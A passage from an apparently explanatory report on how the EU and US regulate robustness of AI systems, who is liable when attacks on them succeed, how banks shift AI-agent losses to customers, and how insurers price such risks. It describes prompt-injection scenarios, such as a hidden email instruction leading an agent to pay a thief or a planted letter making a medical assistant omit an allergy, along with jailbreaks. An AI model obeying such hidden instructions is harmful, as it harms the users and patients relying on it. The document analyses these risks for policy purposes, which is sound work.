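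Article 55 covers the largest general-purpose models. The law presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Providers of such models must carry out and document adversarial testing, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* identifies legal problems in both articles and in applying them to current machine learning.

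An EU code of practice explains how providers of the largest models can comply. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), one commitment requires a provider to decide who oversees, owns and monitors risks, and who checks that these arrangements work. The provider must also give those people enough money, staff, information and computing power. Such rules could help a company respond to an attack, but they don't measure how easily an attack succeeds.

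Some of the best-documented attacks fall outside Article 15. An office assistant that reads email, such as the one with the EchoLeak flaw, is not on the high-risk list. The list's entry for face recognition also excludes systems that only confirm that people are who they claim to be, such as the face check that the Chinese tax fraudsters defeated.

### Who checks, and from when

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act in July to postpone the duties for high-risk systems, mainly because the technical standards and the national authorities were not ready. The delay is 16 months for stand-alone systems such as credit scoring.

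| AI system | Who checks it | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Most stand-alone high-risk systems, such as credit scoring | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Stand-alone biometric systems on the high-risk list | A notified body, or the provider if it follows harmonised standards | 2 December 2027 |
| AI safety components in products such as medical devices | Whoever the law on that product requires | 2 August 2028 |
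| The largest general-purpose models | The provider, under the Commission's supervision | Already apply |

In a conformity assessment, a provider or a notified body shows that a product meets the rules. A notified body is an independent organisation that a government has authorised to inspect products. Most providers of stand-alone systems will carry out their own assessments, so a bank that buys a credit-scoring model may be relying on its supplier's claim that the model meets the rules.

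There may also be too few inspectors. Under certain conditions, notified bodies that already inspect products such as medical devices may assess the AI in them for 18 months after the amendment took effect. According to the National Law Review, it took effect on 27 July 2026, so this permission expires in January 2028, six months before the duties for such products begin. Once it expires, only bodies with a separate designation under the AI Act can assess the AI in these products.

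Older designs can remain exempt from the new duties for longer. A provider that lawfully sold one unit of a system before the relevant date can keep selling identical units without a new assessment until it significantly changes the design. This spares firms from recertifying unchanged products, but it could also discourage improvement. A provider whose scan reader proved easy to fool might avoid redesigning it, since doing so could trigger the full set of duties.

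### The missing standards

A harmonised standard is a detailed technical document that the Commission has accepted as a way to comply. If a provider follows it, the law presumes that the product meets the requirements the standard covers. Such a standard could specify tests and numerical thresholds for "appropriate" robustness.

The first harmonised standard for the AI Act is EN 18286:2026, according to *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*, a report on the Spanish engineering site Ingenieros.es of the Commission's announcement on 19 October 2026. The standard covers quality management, meaning how a provider organises and documents its work, so providers still had no harmonised standard for resistance to attacks when it appeared.

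The choice of tests will largely determine what Article 15 means in practice, so it matters who chooses them. On 27 November, the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the drafting of AI standards more open (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). A standard that relied on a fixed list of old attacks would take little work to apply, but Nasr and colleagues' tests of 12 defences suggest that it would miss much of what a determined attacker could do.

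### How the Cyber Resilience Act fits in

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) covers hardware and software products with or without AI. Manufacturers must design them with security in mind and provide security updates. Products such as smart door locks, alarm systems and baby monitors must undergo a stricter conformity assessment.

If a manufacturer's declaration under the Cyber Resilience Act shows that a high-risk AI system meets that law's essential requirements, the system also counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act, as far as the declaration covers them. A declaration that covered passwords and updates but not poisoned training data would not satisfy the part of Article 15 on data poisoning.

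Under the law, online services count as part of a product only if the product can't work without them and the manufacturer developed them or had them developed. The manufacturer of a smart lock is responsible for its own cloud software, but a general-purpose model that it rents from another company probably doesn't count as part of the lock. The manufacturer would then have to secure the lock even though the model, its most easily manipulated component, belongs to someone else.

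Standards for the Cyber Resilience Act are also late. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute put 17 proposed standards up for approval in August (Poireault, 2026, *ETSI Proposes 17 Cybersecurity Standards to Support EU CRA*). The first European standard for the law appeared on 18 November (European Commission, *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*).

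### Cars and medical devices

Vehicle and medical regulators have long approved products before sale. In the EU, a carmaker needs a national authority's approval for each type of vehicle. A United Nations regulation has applied to all new vehicles in the EU since July 2024. It requires the authority to also audit how the company manages cybersecurity, and the resulting certificate lasts at most three years. American carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, and the regulator mostly steps in afterwards, through recalls.

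The AI Act mostly leaves cars to these vehicle rules, which should include equivalents of Article 15 "in due course". The 2026 amendment treats machinery similarly but sets a deadline of 2 August 2028. Until the vehicle rules change, an authority can approve a car without anyone testing whether stickers on road signs make it misread them.

In the EU, medical devices remain under both the AI Act and medical device law, and a notified body checks most diagnostic software. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many devices before sale. Since 2023, makers of devices that can connect to the internet have also had to submit a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after sale. The FDA can approve a list of future changes to an AI model in advance, along with the tests the maker will run on each. This lets a maker repair a weakness without waiting for a new review.

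Certifying medical AI does not protect a patient whose doctor pastes a scan into a general chatbot. Clusmann and colleagues tested four general-purpose models, none of which was an approved medical device. Approval protects patients only if hospitals use the approved product, and staff may prefer a newer, more convenient chatbot.

### The American release framework

The United States has no equivalent of Article 15. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which directs agencies to develop a classified benchmark for the hacking abilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing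 it to other trusted partners. The order states that it doesn't authorise mandatory licensing.

Critics think the arrangement has become licensing anyway. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), in the magazine Lawfare, calls it a "de facto" licensing system. Conner sets out the argument in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, written for the Center for American Progress, a think tank that often opposes the administration. Ten days after the order, the government used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw two models. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and the news site Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared a broad launch. Conner argues that developers who have seen what happened to Anthropic can't treat later requests as optional.

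The legal basis for compulsion is doubtful. Just Security points out that a mandatory scheme would need authority from Congress, which the order doesn't invoke. But Conner's argument is about pressure, and it fits the events of June and July. Kristian Stout, who supports the order, had already warned in the ICLE's *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026) that a review built on classified benchmarks could become gatekeeping that favours established companies.

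Whether or not the framework amounts to licensing, its benchmark measures how well a model can attack computers. It does not measure robustness to attack, which Article 15 covers. A model could score low on hacking and avoid review, yet still obey any instruction hidden in an email.

A model's dangerous abilities matter more if users can jailbreak its safeguards. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that the June withdrawal of a frontier model apparently followed a jailbreak report from Amazon, without formal testing or an agreed threshold. If so, the government acted on evidence of an adversarial weakness, but no developer could have known in advance how much resistance to jailbreaks would be enough.

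The rules may have become clearer since then, but the public can't tell, because the administration reportedly finished the framework in early August and didn't publish it. The campaign group Protect Democracy is suing for information about it, according to *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026). One reason to keep the hacking tests secret is that they could help attackers. But a hospital choosing a model can't use an unpublished standard to judge the model's safety.

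### Comiter's proposal for compulsory security programmes

In 2019 Marcus Comiter proposed a different approach in *Attacking Artificial Intelligence*, a policy report for Harvard's Belfer Center. He argues that attacks on AI exploit limits of current machine learning that, unlike ordinary software bugs, nobody can yet fix. He therefore recommends that regulators require "AI Security Compliance" programmes, in which an organisation considers the risk of attack before it deploys an AI system, makes attacks harder to carry out and plans how to respond to them.

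These programmes would be compulsory for government uses of AI, for companies that sell AI to the government, and for private uses where an attack could severely harm society. They would be optional elsewhere to avoid holding back innovation.

Comiter exaggerates the danger in places. His report opens with a terrorist who paralyses cities by putting $1.50 worth of tape on stop signs, but the stickers in Wang and colleagues' tests rarely worked on commercial cars. The proposal doesn't depend on that scenario, though. If a weakness can't be removed, it makes sense to decide whether to use the system at all and to plan for its failure, even when attacks are rare.

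The AI Act now does part of what Comiter asked for, imposing duties on high-risk uses and lighter rules on the rest. His proposed requirement for government purchases would go further by also covering systems outside the high-risk list, such as an AI office assistant in a ministry.

### Does a certificate go out of date?

Comiter based his proposal on the security standard that companies must meet to handle payment cards, and the history of that standard supports the main objection to his proposal. The American retailer Target passed an assessment against the standard in September 2013. About two months later, criminals began stealing the details of 40 million cards from its systems. AI systems and their connectors change faster than shop tills, and a defence that stops every known attack can fail as soon as someone designs a new attack against it.

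An outdated certificate can be worse than none. If a hospital stops training doctors to work without its scan reader because the reader is certified, a later attack will do more damage than it would have before.

A good compliance scheme makes firms take precautions that help against any attack. In the invoice example, a hijacked agent diverted $180,000 in the hour before anyone noticed. If the firm had been required to monitor payments and have a plan for switching the agent off within ten minutes, it would have lost $30,000 at the same rate, whatever trick the attacker used. Records also let investigators identify the false payments and the other customers who were exposed.

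This reply is convincing for duties that continue after the sale, such as updates, monitoring and incident reports, but weak for a one-off inspection. Some European rules impose such continuing duties. Article 15 applies throughout a system's life, and the Commission must publish guidance by September 2027 on monitoring high-risk systems after sale. There is no evidence yet that these duties reduce losses from attacks on AI, because most of them have not begun to apply.

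A mathematical certificate holds against new attacks as long as they change the input by no more than the certified radius. Retraining the model voids the certificate, so the calculation must be run again. A legal standard could likewise tie each approval to a particular version of a system and a stated threat model, and require a new test, with attacks designed for that system, whenever either one changes.

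## Who is liable when an attack succeeds

A criminal who exploits a weakness in an AI system owes the victim compensation, but victims can rarely find the criminal or get their money back. The loss then falls on the company that made the system, the firm that used it or the victim. The rules that decide who pays also affect safety, because anyone who expects to pay has a reason to prevent attacks.

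### Software as a product in European law

Under strict liability, a manufacturer pays for harm from a defective product even if it was careful. A 1985 directive introduced this rule across Europe for ordinary goods, but lawyers disagreed about whether it covered software. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) settles this by defining software as a product, whether it runs on the customer's device or the supplier's servers, and it treats a company that develops an AI system as the system's manufacturer.

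The new rules apply to products that reach the EU market after 8 December 2026, a date the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) brought forward by one day. Older products stay under the 1985 rules. Older AI systems may not stay under them for long, because a substantial change makes a system a new product, even if the change comes from a software update or the system's continued learning.

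A directive binds governments, which had to write this one into national law by 9 December 2026. Germany's cabinet approved a draft law in December 2025, but there is no complete count yet of the countries that have finished. A delay could hurt victims, who normally can't rely on a directive against a private company until their country has adopted it. National courts must interpret existing law to fit the directive as far as they can, and a government that is late may have to compensate the victim.

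Victims can use the directive to sue a manufacturer, or an importer if the manufacturer is outside the EU. They can't use it to sue a hospital or bank that only uses the system, though other national laws may allow that. A firm that substantially modifies a system and then puts it into service also counts as a manufacturer, so a hospital that retrains a model for its own use could become one.

Manufacturers are also liable for components they choose to build into their products, including online services. Under this directive, unlike under the Cyber Resilience Act, a language model that a smart-lock maker rents from another company probably counts as part of the lock. If a burglar manipulates the model into opening the door and injures the owner, the owner can sue the lock maker, and the model's developer if the model was defective. Volunteers who publish free software are exempt, but a company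 that builds it into a commercial product is not.

### When a weakness counts as a defect

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. A weakness in cybersecurity can be a defect, and warning users about a defect does not remove it. A maker therefore couldn't excuse an unsafe AI assistant by stating in the terms of use that the assistant might follow hidden instructions.

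But every leading model has such weaknesses. Contestants broke all 22 models in the 2025 competition, so a maker can argue that people aren't entitled to expect a degree of safety that no maker can achieve. Under the directive, a model also isn't defective merely because a rival's model is safer, even if attacks succeed 8.5% of the time on the first and 0.5% on the second.

A court has to judge the whole product, and a maker can limit what its product does even if it can't make the underlying model resist attack. An assistant that reads documents from strangers and can change a prescription without approval may be defective because its maker should never have given it that power. This argument seems more promising for victims than comparing attack success rates.

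Courts must presume that a product is defective if it breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm the victim suffered. The AI Act's robustness duties could eventually help victims in this way, but the EU has postponed them. Until they apply, victims will depend on other rules, such as those that already require security in medical devices.

Once the victim has established a defect, Article 13 prevents courts from reducing the manufacturer's liability because a third party also contributed to the damage. Recital 55, part of the directive's official explanation, gives the example of someone who exploits a security vulnerability. But a successful attack doesn't prove that the product was defective, and courts can reduce the award if the victim was also at fault, for example by carelessly failing to install an update.

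Manufacturers can usually escape liability by showing that a defect probably arose after the sale. They can't use this defence if the defect is the lack of a security update they could have supplied. The directive doesn't oblige anyone to issue updates, but manufacturers that don't may have to pay compensation for the resulting harm. Cloud software providers also can't blame customers for failing to install a fix, because the providers install fixes on their own servers, as Microsoft did for the EchoLeak flaw.

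### How a victim can prove the case

Victims normally have to prove the damage, the defect and the link between them. Someone injured by a hijacked model can rarely do this alone, since the company holds the records. If the claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company fails to comply, the court must presume the product was defective.

Even with the records, a victim may be unable to show why a model behaved as it did. The court must then presume the defect, the causal link or both if proof is excessively difficult, for instance because of technical complexity, and the victim shows that the defect or link is likely. Recital 48 names machine learning as one source of such complexity, and victims don't have to explain how the model works. The manufacturer may still offer evidence to rebut the presumption. Since the directive doesn't define "likely"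 as a percentage, courts in different countries may well require different degrees of likelihood.

### Could the manufacturer have discovered the weakness?

A manufacturer is also exempt if it proves that the defect could not have been discovered with the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge accessible at the time. A company therefore can't avoid liability by showing that its own engineers hadn't read the research.

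Adversarial weaknesses as a general category clearly fail this test, because researchers have been publishing work on them for more than a decade. But a manufacturer could reply that it knew only that models can be attacked, and had no way to find the particular sentence that broke its model.

Courts have dealt with a similar argument under the 1985 rules. In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), patients in England had caught hepatitis C from transfusions. The suppliers knew that some blood carried the virus but had no way to tell which bags were infected. The High Court rejected the defence because the suppliers knew the risk existed. Germany's Federal Court of Justice had taken a similar view in 1995, in a case about a mineral water bottle that exploded because of a tiny crack. These rulings don't bind courts that apply the new directive, but its wording is close to the old one's, and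 undiscovered jailbreaks raise a similar problem, since AI developers know that jailbreaks exist but can't find them all.

The defence that a weakness was undiscoverable might still succeed after an entirely new kind of attack, though perhaps not for long. Under Recital 52, the defence depends on what was discoverable while the manufacturer controlled the product, and a company that can still update a product still controls it. If researchers publish a technique in March, a cloud provider will struggle to argue that the weakness was undiscoverable in June. Countries may also restrict the defence. Finland and Luxembourg excluded it altogether under the old rules, and the new directive lets countries keep such exceptions if they notify the Commission.

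### Losses the directive leaves out

The directive entitles individuals to compensation for only three kinds of damage: personal injury, damage to property and the loss of private data. The table applies these limits to some possible results of an attack, assuming the AI system was defective.

| Result of the attack | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| A medical assistant recommends a dose that injures a patient | Yes |
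| A smart oven overheats and burns a kitchen | Yes, but not the oven itself |
| An agent deletes a family's photographs | Yes, unless the family can restore them free of charge |
| An agent deletes a company's records | No |
| An agent sends someone's private messages to a stranger | No, though data protection law may apply |
| An agent pays a thief | No |

Money paid to a thief is a pure economic loss, meaning a financial loss that does not result from injury or property damage. The directive does not require manufacturers to compensate victims for such losses, and companies cannot claim under it for losses of any kind. It therefore gives the strongest protection against attacks that have mostly happened in experiments, such as those on medical AI, and none against payment fraud, where criminals have the clearest motive.

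### Negligence and the crimes of other people

The United States has no equivalent directive. State law governs most claims, which are usually for negligence. The victim must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and so caused harm of a kind the law compensates.

Judge Learned Hand expressed the idea of reasonable care as a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A defendant is careless if it omits a precaution when

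B < P × L

B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of that harm. In the earlier invoice example, a hijacked agent diverted $180,000 in an hour, and staff could prevent this by checking about seven payments an hour to new accounts. If each check costs $2, B is about $14 an hour. The checks are worthwhile if the chance of an attack in any hour is above about 1 in 12,500, or one attack every six years for a firm that works 2,000 hours a year. Courts seldom make this calculation explicitly, and a firm would find it hard to estimate P for attacks on AI.

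The defendant may then argue that the criminal, not its own carelessness, caused the harm. American courts once commonly treated a deliberate crime as breaking the chain of causation. Most now ask whether the crime was foreseeable, and especially whether the risk of such a crime made the defendant's conduct careless. In *Kline v. 1500 Massachusetts Avenue Apartment Corp.* (1970), a federal appeals court held a landlord liable for an attack on a tenant because the landlord had let security decline despite repeated crimes in the building.

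On this reasoning, a developer that publishes success rates for prompt injection would struggle to argue that an injection was unforeseeable. That could discourage companies from publishing, since their own test results become evidence against them. But a jury may also consider a failure to test careless in itself.

### When only money is lost

Under the economic loss rule in American law, a victim who has suffered no injury or property damage generally can't recover lost money through a negligence or product liability claim, and has to rely on a contract. Judges justify the rule mainly by saying that a single mistake could otherwise make a company liable to an unlimited number of people, and that businesses can decide in advance who will bear a financial risk.

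States apply the rule differently to cyberattacks. In *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018), hackers had stolen personal data on about 62,000 employees from a Pennsylvania medical group and used some of it to file false tax returns. The state's supreme court let the employees sue for their financial losses because the employer had a duty to protect the data, whether or not a contract required it. The hackers' crime did not shield the employer from the claim. The same year, in *Community Bank of Trenton v. Schnuck Markets*, a federal appeals court applying Illinois and Missouri law rejected a claim by banks that had lost money when hackers stole card details from a supermarket.

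In May 2025, a Georgia judge allowed Delta to pursue claims of gross negligence and computer trespass against CrowdStrike over the CrowdStrike outage, but did not decide whether the company was liable. CrowdStrike had argued that the two companies' contract governed the dispute. Gross negligence is harder to prove than ordinary carelessness, but it may let a customer recover more than a contract's limit on damages.

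No American court appears to have decided who pays after an evasion attack, a poisoning attack or a prompt injection. Recent rulings on AI mostly concern systems that did harm without an attacker. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida let a mother pursue product liability claims over a chatbot that her son had used before his suicide, but only for defects in the app's design and not for the ideas in its conversations. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed that distinction.

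### Is a jailbreak the user's own misuse?

A developer sued over a jailbreak can argue that the user deliberately defeated its safeguards. OpenAI made a similar argument in November 2025 while defending a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide. It said the teenager had bypassed ChatGPT's protections in breach of its terms.

Cases about machinery support this. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), a factory had cut a hole in the safety gate of a moulding machine, and a worker later injured his hand through it. New York's highest court held that the manufacturer wasn't liable, because the machine had been safe when it left the manufacturer.

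The comparison helps developers less when a safeguard is easy to defeat. In many states, misuse is a defense for a manufacturer only if it was unforeseeable, and developers test for jailbreaks because they expect people to try them. A jury may also divide the blame. In August 2025, a Miami jury found Tesla one-third responsible for a fatal crash in which a driver using its Autopilot system had looked away to find a dropped phone. The driver's mistake reduced the compensation Tesla owed but did not eliminate it.

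Who suffers the harm also matters. A user who jailbreaks a chatbot and is hurt following its dangerous advice has contributed to the injury. If the user hurts a stranger instead, the stranger has done nothing wrong, though the developer can still blame the user. The misuse argument doesn't apply to indirect prompt injection, because a user who asks for a summary of an email with hidden instructions in it is using the product as intended.

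### A patient injured by a manipulated assistant

Suppose a hospital uses an AI assistant to summarise medical records. Someone hides text in a letter from an outside clinic that makes the assistant leave a serious allergy out of its summary. A doctor then prescribes the wrong drug, and the patient suffers losses of 400,000 euros or dollars.

In the EU, the patient could sue the assistant's maker without having to prove that the maker was careless. If the court finds the assistant defective, the maker owes the patient the whole €400,000, even if the hospital was also at fault. The maker can then try to recover part of it from the hospital. A contract between the maker and the hospital can't reduce what the maker owes the patient.

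The maker's best reply may be that the faulty summary was information, which the directive doesn't treat as a product. In a 2021 case involving the newspaper publisher KRONE, the EU's Court of Justice held that a newspaper was not a defective product even though its column told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. The patient could answer that the defect here was in software that followed a stranger's instruction, and the directive explicitly covers software that causes damage when it runs. That answer seems stronger, but the courts have not settled the point.

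In the United States, the patient would probably start with a claim against the doctor and hospital, arguing that they should have checked the original record. A claim against the maker would be harder. States disagree about whether software is a product, and a precedent about printed advice could also weaken the claim. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court refused to hold a publisher liable to two people who became seriously ill after relying on its mushroom guide. Federal law also blocks many state claims over devices that have passed the FDA's most demanding review, though most AI devices go through a less demanding one.

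Even a patient who wins in court may not receive full compensation. Suppose a jury awards $400,000 and assigns 60% of the fault to the attacker, 25% to the hospital and 15% to the maker. In some states, juries can assign fault to the attacker and each party pays only its own share. The hospital would then owe $100,000 and the maker $60,000, and the patient would have to recover the other $240,000 from an attacker nobody can find. In other states, the hospital or the maker might have to pay the full $400,000.

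### A customer whose agent pays a thief

Suppose a customer gives an AI agent the password to a bank account, and a hidden instruction in an email gets the agent to send $5,000 to a thief. The customer has lost only money, so the EU directive gives no claim against the agent's maker, and the economic loss rule probably blocks one in most American states. The contract is unlikely to help much. OpenAI's consumer terms, for example, have limited its liability to $100 or the previous year's fees, whichever is greater. European consumer law restricts such limits more, but whether it compensates lost money depends on the country.

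The customer's only remaining option is to seek a refund from the bank. EU law requires banks to refund unauthorised payments promptly, and the customer bears at most €50 of the loss unless they acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. A bank could argue that sharing a password with an agent was grossly negligent, or that the customer had authorised whatever the agent did.

In the United States, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and its implementing rules, Regulation E, limit a consumer's loss from an unauthorised transfer to $50 if the consumer reports a stolen password within two business days. The limit rises to $500 for later reports, and consumers can lose more if they ignore a bank statement for over 60 days. But a transfer generally doesn't count as unauthorised if the consumer gave the password to the person who made it. Under Regulation E, sharing a password therefore shifts liability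 to the consumer, as Beliūnas (2026) points out in *Banks are locking out AI Agents and shifting the losses to customers*.

That is clear enough when the agent makes a mistake. But if a thief has hijacked the agent, the customer can argue that the thief ordered the payment and never had permission. The bank can reply that the thief never had the password, and that the payment came from an agent the customer had given access to the account. Regulation E protects consumers who are tricked into handing over a password, but here the customer gave it willingly to a legitimate service. The underlying law dates from 1978, and its drafters did not consider software that might follow a stranger's instructions.

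American banks began to take a position in the autumn of 2026. On a 13 October earnings call, JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said the bank would block outside AI agents from customers' accounts because they were "just too risky for clients and for JPMorgan" (Hong, 2026, *‘You don’t want rogue agents'*). *Agents IA* (ActuIA, 2026) reports that JPMorgan warned the same day that customers who gave an agent their login would bear the losses. In *Jamie Dimon warns AI agents accessing bank accounts shift liability to customers* (2026), the financial news site 24/7 Wall St. gives a more cautious version, in which Dimon said only that responsibility for misuse could shift.

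Other banks wrote similar positions into their communications and contracts:

- Bank of America warned customers in October that they could be responsible for what an agent did with access they had given it, subject to consumer protection law, according to Keverenge (2026), in *Bank of America is begging customers not to hand their passwords*.
- Citibank's November terms treat everything an outside agent does as the customer's own act, even if someone has hacked the agent. This comes from 송 (2026), in *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다*, an article on a Korean news site, which adds that JPMorgan and PNC had changed their terms first.
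- From 24 November, requests sent through an outside AI tool "may be treated" as coming directly from the customer, according to Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement*.

These terms may protect the banks less than they appear to. The 1978 law doesn't let consumers sign away their rights under it, so a bank can't use a contract to make them pay more for an unauthorised transfer than the law allows. If a court decides that a hijacked agent's payment was unauthorised, Citibank's clause won't change who pays. The banks' terms are better understood as an attempt to have such payments counted as authorised.

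Large sums depend on whether a payment is classed as authorised. JPMorgan lost $500 million to fraud in 2024, including about $200 million spent reimbursing customers, according to American Banker's *Chase launches new anti-scam program*. The bank also handled thousands of claims from customers who had been misled into authorising payments, and consumer advocates complain that victims of such scams bear the loss. Treating a hijacked agent's payments as authorised would put its owner in the same position.

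California is examining whether banks are unfairly shifting losses from AI agents onto customers, according to PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026). Lawyers quoted in Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* expect litigation. TSG's *Agentic AI Raises Liability Issues* reports that Mike Lozanoff, JPMorgan's head of merchant services, said it was unclear who would have to put things right if an agent bought something by mistake.

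Businesses have less protection than consumers. Under the commercial code that American states have adopted, a business generally bears the loss from a fraudulent payment if its bank followed a reasonable security procedure that both had agreed to. The firm whose agent diverted $180,000 would probably bear the loss.

The banks can reasonably argue that they shouldn't bear the loss, because they didn't build the agent, can't inspect it and may be unable to tell its requests from the customer's. But the customer can't repair the agent either. If the loss stays with the customer, the agent's maker risks only its reputation, even though it is in the best position to prevent the next attack.

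Better technical safeguards could prevent some of these disputes. According to Hong, the German bank Scalable Capital lets customers connect ChatGPT or Claude, but customers have to approve each trade and the assistants can't withdraw money. Meta is working on a standard for agents to identify themselves and show that they have the customer's permission. A bank would then know that an agent was acting, but a hijacked agent would also have the customer's permission, so the bank would still need to ask the customer about unusual payments.

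### Proposals for new liability rules

The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022. It would have applied to claims based on fault, including those against firms that use AI. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that a company's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. The directive would have made some claims for lost money easier to prove, but only where national law already allowed them. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law.

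On 22 October 2026, the European Parliament debated whether to revive the withdrawn AI liability proposal (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said that nobody calls an exploding phone charger innovative, and that people hold its manufacturer liable. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right Swedish member, replied that the EU already has a full set of rules in the AI Act, parts of which have yet to take effect.

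The unresolved cases are mainly those in which an attack costs people money or harms a business, and neither side's argument quite addressed them. The 2024 directive already treats an AI system that injures someone much like van Sparrentak's charger. Kokalari's reply is also incomplete, because the AI Act regulates companies and doesn't give victims a general right to compensation. A new law would do little for the customer whose agent paid a thief unless it directly covered financial and business losses.

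A California law in force since January 2026 prevents companies that develop or use AI from arguing in court that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can dispute causation and foreseeability, however, so they may still blame an attacker. The AI LEAD Act, which two senators introduced in Congress in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products under federal law.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). How far this would cover attacks depends on whose intentions define "unintended", because a hijacked agent does what the attacker intends but not what its user or developer intended. If the final text considers only the attacker's intention, it could exclude victims of prompt injection. "Third parties"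 might also exclude the agent's own user, who is often the one who loses money.

Liability has some support within the AI industry. Stanciuc notes that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. Such a framework would cover a vulnerable model only if it could also attack others, as a hijacked model could.

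### Does liability produce safer AI or less of it?

Supporters of liability argue that companies neglect harm they don't pay for. Suppose a supplier can fix a weakness for $1 million, and attacks would otherwise cost its 1,000 customers $3,000 each, or $3 million in total. No single customer would pay for the fix, and few would sue over $3,000. If the supplier has to cover the losses, it saves $2 million by fixing the weakness.

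Strict liability can also give a company more reason to look for better protection as dependence on AI grows, even if it already takes every worthwhile precaution. Suppose that after those precautions, attacks still cost victims an average of 5 cents per decision. The harm is $50,000 a year at a million decisions and $50 million at a billion. Under negligence law, the company owes nothing in either case because it was careful. Under strict liability that covered such losses, its bill would grow with use.

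Opponents point out that a company can also avoid liability by not selling the product. If the repair in the example cost $5 million instead of $1 million, the supplier would save money by leaving the weakness unrepaired, paying the $3 million and charging each customer $3,000 more. If customers refused to pay the increase, it would withdraw the product. Withdrawal is good if the product is worth less than the harm it causes, but bad if many of its benefits go to people who don't pay for it, such as patients who wait less time for a diagnosis.

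Evidence from medical devices suggests that liability can either encourage or discourage innovation. Galasso and Luo (2017), in *Tort Reform and Innovation*, found that American laws limiting the liability of doctors and hospitals were associated with fewer patents for medical devices, perhaps because doctors had less reason to buy safer equipment. In *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022), they found that after patients injured by jaw implants sued the companies that had supplied the plastics, suppliers withdrew from the market and patenting of new implants fell substantially.

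The second result could also occur with general-purpose AI. A plastics company earned very little from each implant but risked being sued over all of them. Similarly, a model developer might earn a few cents from a medical app and face a claim for a patient's injury. Congress responded to the implant problem in 1998 by protecting most suppliers of implant materials from such claims, while leaving the implants' manufacturers liable. The EU directive instead makes suppliers of defective components liable to the victim alongside the product's manufacturer.

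Liability also deters less when the damage exceeds what a company can pay. If injuries at one hospital would bankrupt a supplier with $10 million in assets, the supplier loses no more when an attack injures patients at 1,000 hospitals. It therefore has too little incentive to protect the other 999, and the patients would collect only a small part of what they were owed.

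## How insurers treat attacks on AI

When the law leaves a firm to bear a loss, the firm can try to insure against it. An insurer takes on many customers' losses in return for a fixed yearly payment from each, called a premium. To set the premium, the insurer needs data on how often losses happen and how much they cost. It also needs most customers not to claim at the same time. Attacks on AI make both requirements harder to meet.

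### How an insurer sets a price

In the earlier hospital example, each of 1,000 hospitals had a 1% chance each year of an attack on its scan reader. Suppose an attack costs a hospital $1 million. The average loss is then $10,000 per hospital per year, so the premium has to be at least that much. If the attacks are independent, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year, and more than 20 less than once in 500 years. With $10 million from premiums and another $10 million in reserve, it can pay the claims in almost any year.

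If the hospitals all share one model, the average loss is the same, but all 1,000 claims arrive together about once a century and total $1 billion. The insurer now needs $990 million in reserve. If investors want 5% a year for putting that money at risk, their return adds $500 to each premium when the attacks are independent and $49,500 when the hospitals share a model. The premium therefore rises from $10,500 to $59,500.

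The calculation assumes the insurer knows that the chance is 1%. If it could be anywhere from 0.1% to 5%, the average loss could range from $1,000 to $50,000. At a premium of $10,500, a hospital that knows its system is weak will buy cover, but one that knows its system is secure may not, leaving the insurer with the worst risks, a problem economists call adverse selection. A survey by the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, found hints of this. Firms that used generative AI heavily, or had already had a serious incident, tended to be more interested in insurance.

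### Why past losses are a poor guide

*The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen 2026), a CSIS paper, illustrates how widely AI losses vary. A false answer from Air Canada's chatbot cost the airline 812 Canadian dollars, the engineering firm Arup lost $25 million to a deepfake of its executives, and Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case. None of these losses came from an attack on an AI system, so insurers can learn even less from them about adversarial weaknesses than about AI in general.

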